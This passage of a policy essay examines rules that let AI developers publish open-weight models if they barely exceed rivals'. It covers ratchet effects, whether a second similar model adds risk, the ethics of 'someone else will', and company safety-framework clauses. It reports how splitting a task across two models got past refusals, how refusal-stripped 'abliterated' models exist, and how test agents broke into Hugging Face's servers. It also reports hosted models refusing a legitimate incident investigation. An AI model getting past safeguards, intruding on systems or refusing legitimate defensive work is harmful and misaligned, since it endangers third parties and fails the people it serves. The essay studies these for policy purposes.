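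If every developer instead applies the rule with a tolerance of zero, nobody may exceed the best model, so C stops rising. The relative rule then works as a fixed threshold, set at whatever level was available when the last developer joined. That level might already be too high, and the threshold would last only until someone left the arrangement or a newcomer ignored it. A single release would then raise the limit for everybody permanently. The Frontier Model Forum mentions an idea of this kind, a commitment by developers to keep their standards as strict as the current ecosystem baseline, but it would hold C still only if it covered everyone capable of raising it.

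### Measurement errors act as a tolerance

A developer with a tolerance of zero may still exceed C, because it has to estimate C. Suppose a rival's model is at 56 and the follower measures it at 59. The follower then publishes its own model at 59, thinking it has only matched the rival, and C is now 59. If it had measured 53 instead, it would have published at 53 and C would have stayed at 56. Because overestimates raise C permanently and underestimates don't lower it, errors push C upward even if developers' estimates are right on average.

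There are reasons to expect companies to overestimate their competitors' models. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may rely on a competitor's public statements, which can be incomplete, draw on tests that are not comparable, or exaggerate the model's performance. Competitive pressure also gives the company a reason not to check those statements closely. OpenAI's known error with gpt-oss, by contrast, was to underestimate what the Chinese models could do. That is the safer mistake for this purpose, but making it deliberately each time would be expensive for a company.

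### A worked example

In this invented example, C starts at 50, and a model at 70 or above would create an unacceptable risk. A Western developer follows the relative rule with a tolerance of 2 and publishes a model at the rule's limit after each foreign release. The foreign developers do not apply the rule.

The table gives the value of C after each release under different assumptions. In the first column of numbers, each foreign release scores 6 points higher than the best model already available, whether Western or foreign. In the next column, foreign models reach 56, 62, 68 and 74 regardless of what Western developers do. The last column assumes no Western releases.

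| Release | Foreign models build on the best available | Foreign models keep to their own path | No Western releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First foreign | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| First Western | 58 | 58 | 56 |
| Second foreign | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| Second Western | 66 | 64 | 62 |
| Third foreign | **72** | 68 | 68 |
| Third Western | 74 | **70** | 68 |
| Fourth foreign | 80 | 74 | **74** |

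If foreign developers build on the best available model, the third foreign release crosses the line. Without the two Western releases before it, the fourth would have been the first to cross. Each of those Western releases scored below 70 and only 2 points above the best model then available.

If foreign developers do not build on Western releases, the Western release at 70 is the first to reach the line. It complies with the rule because the best available model is then at 68, but it would have exceeded the original limit of 52 by 18 points. The release brings the crossing forward, although the developer can truthfully say that the next foreign model would have crossed the line anyway. If foreign releases come every six months and Western ones three months after each of them, the Western releases bring the crossing forward by three months, or by six if foreign developers do build on them.

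How much the tolerance matters therefore depends largely on whether foreign developers build on Western models by studying them, copying them or trying to beat them. If they do, each Western addition carries over into every later release, but if they follow their own timetable, its effect ends when the next foreign model arrives.

With a tolerance of zero, the Western developer would leave C exactly as it is in the last column and would never be the first to reach 70. But after the fourth foreign release, it could also publish a model at 74. The formula can't be used to tell whether a second model at that level makes matters worse, because C depends only on the best model, not on how many there are.

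The relative rule is stricter than the fixed line until C approaches 70, and more lenient after that. On the first day of the example, a developer bound only by the fixed line at 70 could publish a model at 69, which would raise C by 19 points at once, whereas the relative rule would limit the developer to 52. A developer could apply both rules and follow whichever limit is lower.

### Ratchet and risk creep

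The example mixes two processes with different causes. Risk creep comes from small steps, and developers who follow the rule can cause it among themselves whenever the tolerance is above zero. In a ratchet, other developers' releases, which can be large, raise the release threshold, and nothing lowers it again. A foreign jump of 6 points is three times the Western tolerance in the example, so it is too large to be creep, but it still raises the Western limit.

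Risk creep and the ratchet are worth distinguishing because a change that stops one may not affect the other. Reducing the tolerance to zero ends the followers' part in risk creep but leaves the ratchet as it was. If every developer in the world adopted a tolerance of 2, the ratchet would end because nobody would be outside the rule, but C would still creep upwards by 2 points at a time.

Most published warnings are about small increases in risk adding up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that minor marginal risks, added one after another indefinitely, could inadvertently lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. In their paper on gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning about successive open-weight releases.

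The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) make a stronger claim, that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. This doesn't follow from the rule alone. With a fixed tolerance of 2 points, growth is linear, and ten releases raise the baseline from 50 to 70. Growth becomes exponential if the tolerance is a percentage. At 4%, the first step from 50 is also 2 points, but the steps get larger as the baseline rises, and the ninth release already passes 70. Risk could also grow faster and faster if more companies publish every year, which the recommendations mention, or if equal steps in test scores produce ever larger steps in harm. Any of these is possible, but someone who claims exponential growth has to say which they mean.

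Koessler and colleagues recommend, for a separate reason, expressing increases in absolute terms rather than as percentages. The same percentage increase means many more extra deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. Absolute terms also keep the permitted increase from growing as the baseline risk rises.

A baseline of hosted models could fall again, because companies can withdraw them. Open-weight models turn a moving baseline into a ratchet because they cannot be withdrawn once released. The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describe making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous one as a "slippery slope", and conclude that developers must not do it. The leapfrogging example suggests that this prohibition would also have to cover comparisons with other companies'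 releases.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, describe two ways in which comparison with competitors could erode safety standards. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a norm and the others quickly lower their own protections to keep up, so the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for the industry. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, several companies each make decisions that add only a little risk and look justified on their own, but the total risk rises without anyone noticing.

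They wrote mainly about companies relaxing the safeguards on their own models, such as the filters on a hosted service, which a company can restore later. For open weights, the equivalent step is publishing the model, which the company cannot undo.

The sudden version could also be very fast with open weights, because companies already host finished models that are more capable than anything people can download. Suppose three Western companies host models at 60, 66 and 75 while C is at 50. With a tolerance of 2, none of them may publish. If a foreign developer then releases a model at 76, all three may publish the next day without training anything new. The tolerance hardly matters here because the limit has moved by 26 points.

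Expectations could start a race even before any company defects. Koessler and colleagues ask whether risk estimates should account for the systems that competitors are expected to release, and warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Suppose two companies each hold an unpublished model at 60, and the best open model is at 50. Each expects the other to publish, so each treats 60 as the baseline and publishes, and both forecasts come true only because the companies acted on them.

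Gradual erosion is harder to detect. Each Western release report in the worked example could truthfully state that the model adds 2 points to what is already available, and someone who read only the latest report would not learn that C had gone from 50 to 70. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that reliance on shifting baselines can foster a false sense of safety, and lists how to measure the build-up of risk across the whole ecosystem as an unsolved problem. Someone has to keep comparing C with its value at a fixed date, even if nobody uses that comparison to decide on releases. That part is fairly simple, but converting the change in C into a change in expected harm is harder.

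Williams and colleagues think a public backlash would be slower if risk increases gradually, although researchers or journalists might notice the trend, particularly after a visible incident. But incidents are an unreliable warning of rare catastrophes. *Beyond the Binary* cautions that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is no evidence that they are safe. A sudden race would at least be obvious, and a government could intervene to stop the three Western releases, but by then it could do nothing about the foreign model at 76.

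### Smaller steps and more developers

The LessWrong post that dismisses marginal risk as an excuse also makes a practical objection to it. A developer can always reduce the marginal risk of a release by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. With a tolerance of 2, a 10-point improvement would fail as a single release but pass as five 2-point releases. The tolerance limits the size of each step but not how often a developer can take one. The post notes that one could instead limit the rate at which a developer adds risk, though its author had not seen anyone propose this.

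Even a limit on the rate would have to account for the number of developers, because a limit that seems cautious for one company could be far too generous for an industry. In the post's example, ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, for a total of 10%. If those increases continued and compounded for a year, the risk would be about 3.3 times as high, whereas a single company would have raised it by about 13%.

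The post also argues that with only about three to ten leading developers, each accounts for between a third and a tenth of the total risk, and a tenth of an unacceptable risk may well be unacceptable. A comment under the post uses an example with three developers to show that this division does not work when the risks are large, because the last developer to arrive then adds very little risk. The author accepted the point and added in a footnote that the risks are also not independent, because developers use similar technology, and if it is safe in one company's hands it is more likely to be safe in another's. However, the author also noted that more developers mean more competition, which might encourage all of them to take greater risks.

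With these corrections, the total risk is less than ten times 1%, because the risks overlap. But they also reveal a further weakness in the rule if the developer states its tolerance as an amount of added risk, because the same release becomes easier to justify as the existing risk grows. In the three-developer example, a tolerance of 5 percentage points would stop the first two developers but let the third go ahead, even though the existing risk is by far the highest when the third releases.

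Another commenter objected that nobody defends building advanced AI by saying that their marginal risk is small, and that developers instead believe their participation improves the chances of a good outcome. The author replied that the criticism was of accepting marginal risk as an official concept, not of any individual's motives. The objection is weaker for open-weight releases, because OpenAI cited small marginal risk as one reason for publishing gpt-oss.

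The post's remaining complaint is that developers ought to agree among themselves not to create unacceptable risks, and that judging each release by its marginal risk makes it normal not to try. One reply adds that if a project were dangerous enough, even its own developer would not want to go first, and the problem would be like a stag hunt, where everyone would gladly hold back if they trusted the others to do so. That may be true of a system that could kill its makers, but it seems less true of an ordinary open-weight release, where the publisher gains users and reputation while the possible harm falls mostly on other people. Such a company may prefer to publish regardless of what the others do, so trust alone would not be enough to hold it back.

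### Developers outside the rule

The fourth premise, that some developers ignore the rule, is too weak to support the conclusion. When the tolerance is zero, at least one of those developers must also be able to exceed C and have no fixed limit of its own. A company that publishes only weak models has no effect on C. If every capable developer outside the rule stopped at 70 for its own reasons, C would stop there too, and so would the limit for everyone who follows the rule with a tolerance of zero. Western developers would then be relying on a fixed ceiling that they had not chosen and could not enforce.

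Some Chinese developers have begun to describe such limits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out an approach that Beijing-based Concordia AI developed with Z.AI, formerly Zhipu. The approach divides models into green, yellow and red zones, and a developer is to suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses a red line in an area such as biological threats or cyber attacks. DeepSeek adopted a policy in December 2026 under which it may withhold the weights of its most advanced models, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

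One capable developer without such a limit would be enough to restore the premise. The formula doesn't depend on that developer's nationality, so a Western company that published a model well above the best available one would raise the limit for Chinese companies in the same way. If the followers have a tolerance above zero, they could also take C from 70 to 72, 74 and beyond by themselves, even if other developers kept to their red lines.

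### Whether the baseline can fall

As a statement about capability, the second premise is hard to dispute and, if anything, too mild. C can also rise when nobody publishes a new model, because people find better ways to use the old ones. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner warns that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also points out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability drops quickly once someone has reached it. A task that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. So even when C doesn't rise, more people may become able to use a model at that level.

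Risk depends on defences as well as on capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. For example, if companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders properly, a model that explains how to assemble a virus becomes less dangerous without any change in its weights. A baseline of risk can therefore fall while the baseline of capability stays the same or rises.

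Toner's argument shows when this is likely to happen. The most advanced companies usually develop a dangerous capability some time before models with that capability become widely available. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure improve their security. They could also invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and build better systems for detecting outbreaks. She offers these as sketches and says she is no expert in either field. She thinks trying to keep a fixed capability out of circulation for good would require ever more intrusive controls and still fail, but she supports delaying its spread to make the buffer longer.

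The worked example can include defences if the line moves. Suppose that preparation raises the level at which a model becomes unacceptable by 3 points before each foreign release, so that the line is at 73 for the first, 76 for the second and so on. Without Western additions, foreign models would first cross it with their seventh release, at 92 against a line of 91. If Western releases add 2 points each time and foreign developers build on them, C reaches the line in the fourth round, when a Western model and the line are both at 82. On the earlier timetable, the Western additions bring the crossing forward by fifteen months, compared with six when the line is fixed. If foreign developers keep to their own path, the additions bring it forward by three months whether the line moves or not.

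Small additions therefore still matter even if defences adapt. When defences improve almost as fast as capabilities, a small change in the speed of either can greatly affect when, or whether, capabilities catch up. If preparation moved the line by 6 points each time, foreign releases that each added 6 points would never reach it on their own, but they eventually would with Western additions on top.

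How fast defences can improve is uncertain and probably varies a lot between fields. A software company can send out a security update in a day, but hospitals and water companies may take years to replace old systems, and a new vaccine needs trials and factories. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. Defences can also weaken, for instance when a government stops paying for disease monitoring after a few years without a major outbreak.

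Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model's capability together with the setting in which people will use it and the attackers who might want it, then weighing these against society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model can therefore be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, or above it this year and below it in three years. The variation between societies makes such a threshold awkward to apply to open weights, which reach well-prepared and badly prepared countries alike. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the appropriate threshold for release.

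The relative rule, c ≤ C + d, contains no such adjustment. Its limit rises when someone publishes a more capable model, whether or not anyone has prepared for it, and stays the same when defences fail. If total risk remains tolerable under such a rule, it will be because people outside the companies strengthened their defences quickly enough.

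## Whether a second similar model adds risk

A relative rule lets a developer publish a model that scores 74 as soon as someone else's model that scores 74 is available. This makes sense only if a model m that is no more capable than the best model in E adds almost no risk, so that R(E ∪ {m}) ≈ R(E). The formula c ≤ C + d can't be used to test this assumption, because C doesn't depend on how many models there are or who uses them.

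Williams and colleagues name three conditions under which releasing a second, equally capable model would not add to the risk of deliberate misuse: attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They call the first two questionable and the third unlikely. They were writing about companies that weaken their own safeguards, and publishing weights is an extreme case of that.

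### What attackers know

In the invented example from the start of this subject, a novice attempting a dangerous procedure succeeds 5% of the time with the internet alone and 12% with the best open model. If a hundred people try each year but only 30 know that this model could help, the expected number of successes is 7.1 (3.6 from those 30 and 3.5 from the other 70). A famous Western company then publishes a model that also gives a novice a 12% chance of success, and 90 of the hundred now use one model or the other. The expected number of successes rises to 11.3, although the best available capability has not changed.

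A well-known model can add risk even if it is less capable than one already available. Williams and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who doesn't know which model is the most dangerous and picks a well-known but less capable one. If its developer weakens its safeguards, the terrorist's chances improve, even though a better tool exists elsewhere.

Anyone can find out in a minute that unrestricted models exist. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which means modified to stop refusing requests, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. Finding out which of these models are any good at a particular dangerous task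 takes much longer, and a novice may not be able to judge the answers.

A developer that justifies its release by naming an equally capable rival publicizes that rival, which helps to meet the first condition, that attackers know about it. Probably few would-be attackers read model cards. But how much attackers know varies, and a professional criminal group or an intelligence agency will know the available models far better than someone acting alone.

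### What a capability score leaves out

Switching between two hosted chatbots usually takes a few minutes. Open models differ much more in what they require of the user, and tests of dangerous capability do not measure these differences.

The clearest difference is hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, more than seventeen 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs one such processor, and gpt-oss-20b can run on a good laptop. If a model that fits on one server matched Kimi K3 at some dangerous task, C would not change, but many more people could do the task on a machine that nobody else can observe. They could also rent the hardware for Kimi K3, but that costs money, takes some skill and leaves a payment record.

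The order of the releases therefore matters. A small model released after an equally capable large one adds risk that does not show up in a comparison of their scores, because attackers can run it on a laptop instead of renting servers. Releasing the large model second adds little risk, since attackers would already have an equally capable model that is easier to run.

Other differences are harder to measure:

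- **Fine-tuning.** Smaller models are usually cheaper to train further, so two models with equal scores today may be far apart after an attacker has spent the same modest budget on each.
- **Language.** A model that works well in English and Chinese may be of little use to someone who reads only Indonesian. Kapoor and colleagues mention that people have adapted open models to perform better in particular languages, so a gap of this kind need not last.
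- **Documentation.** Good instructions and ready-made software reduce the skill needed to run or modify a model.
- **Trust in the publisher.** A bank or a government department may refuse to install a Chinese model for fear of hidden behaviour, and accept an American one with the same scores.

Most of these differences make a model more useful to honest people as well as to attackers. Trust in the publisher probably matters much more to a bank, which has auditors and a reputation to protect, than to a criminal who needs one answer. A release can therefore add a lot of benefit and little misuse, or the reverse, depending on how it differs from existing models.

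### Using two models together

The third condition fails most easily when two models have equal scores but different strengths. In the earlier example of a two-step project, a novice using the best existing model succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 20%, or 16% overall. Suppose another developer publishes a model that gives the novice a 20% chance on the first step and 80% on the second. Its average score is the same, and so is the novice's overall chance of success when using it alone. But a novice who uses each model for the step it does best succeeds 64% of the time.

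In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable hosted models, which refused harmful requests, with weaker open models that mostly did not. The user split a forbidden task in two, giving the hosted model the difficult part that looked harmless and the open model the easy part that looked harmful. On 300 programming tasks, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded much more than 3% of the time. For one kind of explicit image, a pair succeeded 30% of the time, and neither model alone exceeded 2%.

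These results are from 2024, and the models are long out of date. The researchers used one language model to write the programming tasks and another to grade the answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation, though they doubt it could explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The gain varied widely. One open model succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 24% when paired with the weakest hosted model.

The experiment by Jones and colleagues is only indirect evidence about a second open model. Much of the gain from combining models came from getting around the hosted model's refusals, and an attacker who has two sets of weights can remove the refusals from both. The remaining gain comes from differences in the models' strengths. Jones and colleagues note that an attacker gains from several models when their strengths are distinct and complementary, and that copies of one model count as a single model.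 A second model may therefore add almost nothing if it was trained in much the same way as the first, but it may add a lot if it was trained on different data.

The open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss had different strengths, since none consistently outperformed the others. But OpenAI did not test what an attacker could do with all of them and gpt-oss together, which is what the third condition is about.

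Jones and colleagues advise developers to keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use, because each new model from any developer can be combined with existing ones. The tenth model on the market creates nine new pairs, and the hundredth creates 99. Most pairs will be useless to an attacker, but nobody can test them all, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't act on a bad result.

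### Risks that grow with use

The three conditions concern people trying to do harm. Models can also cause harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, such as giving bad medical advice or encouraging someone who is suicidal. Williams and colleagues point out that, for this kind of harm, the total stays the same only if the number of people exposed does not rise.

Suppose that 10 million people use an existing open model and that one in a million of them, or 10 people, comes to serious harm each year. A second model with exactly the same faults is then released. It draws 3 million users from the first model and 2 million people who had not used any model before. There are now 12 million users and 12 cases a year, so the second model has added two cases even though an equally capable model was already available. If the 2 million had come from a hosted service with better protection, the number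 of cases would still rise, but by less.

When a model's harm depends on how many people use it, its developer can't dismiss that harm by saying that a similar model is already available. The harm is not necessarily a reason to withhold the second model, because any new users it attracts may also get good medical advice that they could not otherwise have afforded, and this benefit grows with their number too.

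Williams and colleagues think the assumption is even less plausible for loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. If two models each have a 1% chance of causing such an event, the combined chance is 1.99% if the two chances are independent, but only 1% if both models fail in exactly the same circumstances. Such overlap is somewhat plausible, because developers copy each other's methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs. With open weights, however, it makes more sense to count deployments than models. A thousand people running one model without supervision give it a thousand opportunities to go wrong, so a second model adds risk if it leads to more unsupervised deployments or fails in new ways.

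Williams and colleagues suggest that several models that escaped control could also reinforce each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. There is little evidence about this so far. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a combination of its models drove the incident, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. This does not show that the models were more dangerous together than the strongest would have been alone.

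### When withholding a model prevents little

The break-in is also the best-known recent example of why defenders want open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's investigation. The attacking agents had carried out a huge number of small actions, and the log Hugging Face had to analyse contained more than 17,000 events. Its staff first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. In a later report, it identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

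Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company. OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident, confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact.

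Hugging Face, which reported the refusals, has a business that depends on open models, but it does not overstate its case. It says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it has shared its experience with the providers. The providers could give vetted security teams a less restricted service. That would help with the refusals, but defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another company during an attack.

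Smaller organisations may not have the hardware to copy this approach. Hugging Face used a quantised version of GLM-5.2, in which each parameter takes up less memory, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In the comments on the original disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller Qwen model would be enough for a company without large servers, and another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2. Nobody in the thread tested either idea. A smaller model of equal ability would help both defenders and attackers who have one ordinary server.

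Some researchers also need models without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues describe a study that used such models to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult each other. Most hosted models would have suppressed the output being studied.

These examples support having an open model, but not, by themselves, having a second one. Hugging Face needed one capable open model and had one. If GLM-5.2 is such a good substitute for a new Western model that releasing the new one wouldn't help attackers, it might seem that releasing it wouldn't help defenders either.

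A second, Western model may help defenders more than attackers, because the two groups do not have the same substitutes. Attackers can use any model that works, but a hospital or a defence contractor may have rules against Chinese software, or customers who would object to it. If a Western developer withholds an equally capable model, attackers can still use the Chinese one, while these defenders go without. In a July 2026 letter, more than seventy companies made the broader argument that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

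A second model can also reduce one kind of risk. When many products depend on a single model, one flaw in it can affect them all, just as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected computers everywhere because so many used the same kinds of processor. Kapoor and colleagues expect that open models, which are easier to customise, will lead to more varied products and make such shared failures less severe. A second base model should help in the same way, as long as it does not share the first one's flaws.

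Where attackers already have what they need, withholding a model can do real damage for almost no gain in safety. To make this argument, a developer must show that attackers know about the existing model, can run it and would learn nothing more from the new one. Demand for the new model among honest users does not establish any of this.

### "If I do not, someone else will"

Even if the second model made no difference, its developer might still be wrong to publish it. In a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defence that an act makes no difference. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job.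 Glover observes that this argument would excuse almost anything, because someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Yet he finds it very hard to answer, especially for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. As Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?*, consequentialism condemns an act only if it makes a difference, so it seems unable to condemn any one of many acts that are terrible together.

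Glover first deals with acts that make a very small difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Each concludes that he has harmed no one, because nobody notices the loss of one bean, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover answers that when harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole. A release that adds 1 point of risk therefore counts as adding 1 point, even if no test is precise enough to detect it.

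The bandits' reasoning fails because each bean does make a difference. A vote for a candidate who has already won by thousands makes no difference, and neither would a second model that gave attackers nothing new. Glover considers the side effects in such cases. A scientist who refuses to work on weapons can do useful research instead, may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when people who sell a currency weaken confidence in it and cause others to sell. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model may make it easier for the next one to say that everybody does it.

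These effects depend on who is deciding. Glover thinks a refusal by Bertrand Russell would have mattered far more than one by an unknown scientist with a family to support. By the same reasoning, restraint by OpenAI or Google would probably influence others more than restraint by a small start-up.

According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover's essay, Glover accepts that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. The notes say he also raises the problem that people who believed this would use it to excuse terrible behaviour, so it might be better to keep the idea secret. A company that publishes its safety framework cannot keep such a rule secret, so its competitors can read it and claim the same excuse.

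Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, begins from a principle that favours the marginal view: an act harms people only if they end up worse off than they would have been without it. If you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't, you should save the arm. But Parfit denies that this principle settles whether an act is wrong. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, neither shooter changes the outcome. In his view they still act wrongly, because together they kill someone.

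Parfit decides who belongs to such a group by finding the smallest number of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In another of his cases, X has tricked a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once. Y does so because the man is already dying. Parfit concludes that X alone is the murderer, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

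A developer that publishes only because an equal model is already available, and whose release does some good, is in much the same position as Y. A developer that would have published anyway is more like the second shooter. Parfit's test therefore gives a follower a defence, but one that depends on what the follower would have done without the Chinese model, which outsiders can rarely find out.

The asbestos case from tort law, in which the dust from any two of five mines was enough to cause a worker's cancer, is harder for this test. At least four of the mines would have had to take precautions to prevent the cancer. Any four would have been enough, so there is no single smallest group, and Parfit admits that his test needs a further addition for such cases. The courts that would hold every mine liable drop the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's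 conduct.

Williams and colleagues think that AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example through fake sexual images. A company would be in a particularly weak position if it had recognised a risk, installed safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had weakened its own, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. The researchers stress that they have not done a full legal analysis. The comparison with asbestos is also limited, because the worker breathed dust from all five mines, whereas an attacker may use only one of the models. It is much harder to blame the publisher of a model that played no part in the crime.

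Parfit later changed his mind. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does. On his revised view, individuals make the decisions, and each should do whatever has the best expected results given the evidence, including evidence about what others will do. He also remarked that even with two shooters, it would be hard to be sure that either shot alone would have killed. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a more recent chapter, also rejects the view that a group's effects make one member's act wrong, but it uses people's intentions to distinguish right from wrong in these cases. That test could distinguish a developer that wants to help defenders from one that doesn't care who uses its model, though a regulator would struggle to apply it.

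Even Parfit's later view, the one most favourable to developers, requires them to estimate the harm from publishing and compare it with the benefits if the new model might make a difference. Suppose that a new model would cause 100 units of harm if it were the only one of its kind. The developer is 90% sure that the existing model is a perfect substitute for attackers, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is no substitute at all. The expected harm from publishing is then 10 units. The philosophers disagree about acts that certainly make no difference, but developers can seldom be certain that publishing makes none.

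### Which risks fit the assumption

The assumption that a second similar model adds little risk is most reliable for skilled, well-equipped attackers. A state hacking unit knows what is available and has the servers to run it, so a second model with the same strengths gives it almost nothing new. The assumption is also fairly reliable for misuse that is already cheap and widely known, such as making fake sexual images with free tools that run on a laptop, unless the new model makes this noticeably easier. In both cases the developer still has to check whether the new model does well at tasks the older ones do poorly.

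The argument that a second similar model adds little risk is much less reliable for novices attempting something difficult. Novices are the least likely to know which existing model could help them, or to have the hardware to run a very large one. A famous model that is easy to run could therefore make a real difference to them, even if it were no more capable than existing ones. This is a problem for the companies that make the argument, because OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help to novices.

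The assumption that a second similar model adds no risk fails for accidents whenever the new model brings in new users or draws people away from something safer. It fails for loss of control unless the new model only replaces existing deployments and goes wrong in the same circumstances. A developer that relies on comparison with an existing model therefore needs to estimate how many people will use its model who would not have used the existing one, and what they will do with it. Capability tests do not measure this, and most of the evidence appears only after the weights are public.

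## What company policies and EU rules let a rival's release change

By October 2025, at least six Western companies had safety frameworks that took rivals' models into account, according to Williams and colleagues, who reprint the clauses. If a rival released a model, OpenAI and Anthropic could lower the safeguards on their own models, and Google DeepMind could relax the security around its weights. Meta and Amazon defined a dangerous model partly by comparison with rivals' models, so a rival's release could mean that a model no longer counted as dangerous. Microsoft considers existing open-weight models when it judges what its own model adds.

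Most of the clauses that let a developer loosen safeguards after a rival's release were plainly written for hosted models. Publishing weights gives up all of a hosted model's protections at once, so permission to loosen one filter does not include permission to publish the weights.

### Safeguards on a company's own models

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The section lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if another leading developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and assess that lowering its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's,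 and share information to support its claim that they are.

The Frontier Model Forum's summary of this clause is stricter than OpenAI's wording. The summary says OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the adjustment adds no meaningful risk. OpenAI's wording requires rigorous confirmation only of the rival's conduct and just an assessment of the effect on risk, though that effect is much harder to establish than the conduct. OpenAI also defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Lowering safeguards in a way that made attacks killing fifty people more likely would therefore not by itself break the condition.

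Anthropic set fewer conditions in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. It might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation.

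The clause that Williams and colleagues quote set no minimum for the lowered safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says Anthropic promised to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer", but those words are not in the quoted passage. The clause also let Anthropic lower its safeguards based on a forecast, since the rival only had to be close to the threshold. Two companies with such a clause could each lower their safeguards because they expected the other to reach the threshold first.

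Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, contained a much narrower exception. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic adopted the broader clause, which did not require an emergency, in October 2024.

Anthropic then rewrote the whole document as version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version centers on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, puts recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section, and has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without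 adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By that account, a strong rival can affect whether Anthropic keeps developing a model, as well as how it protects one. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

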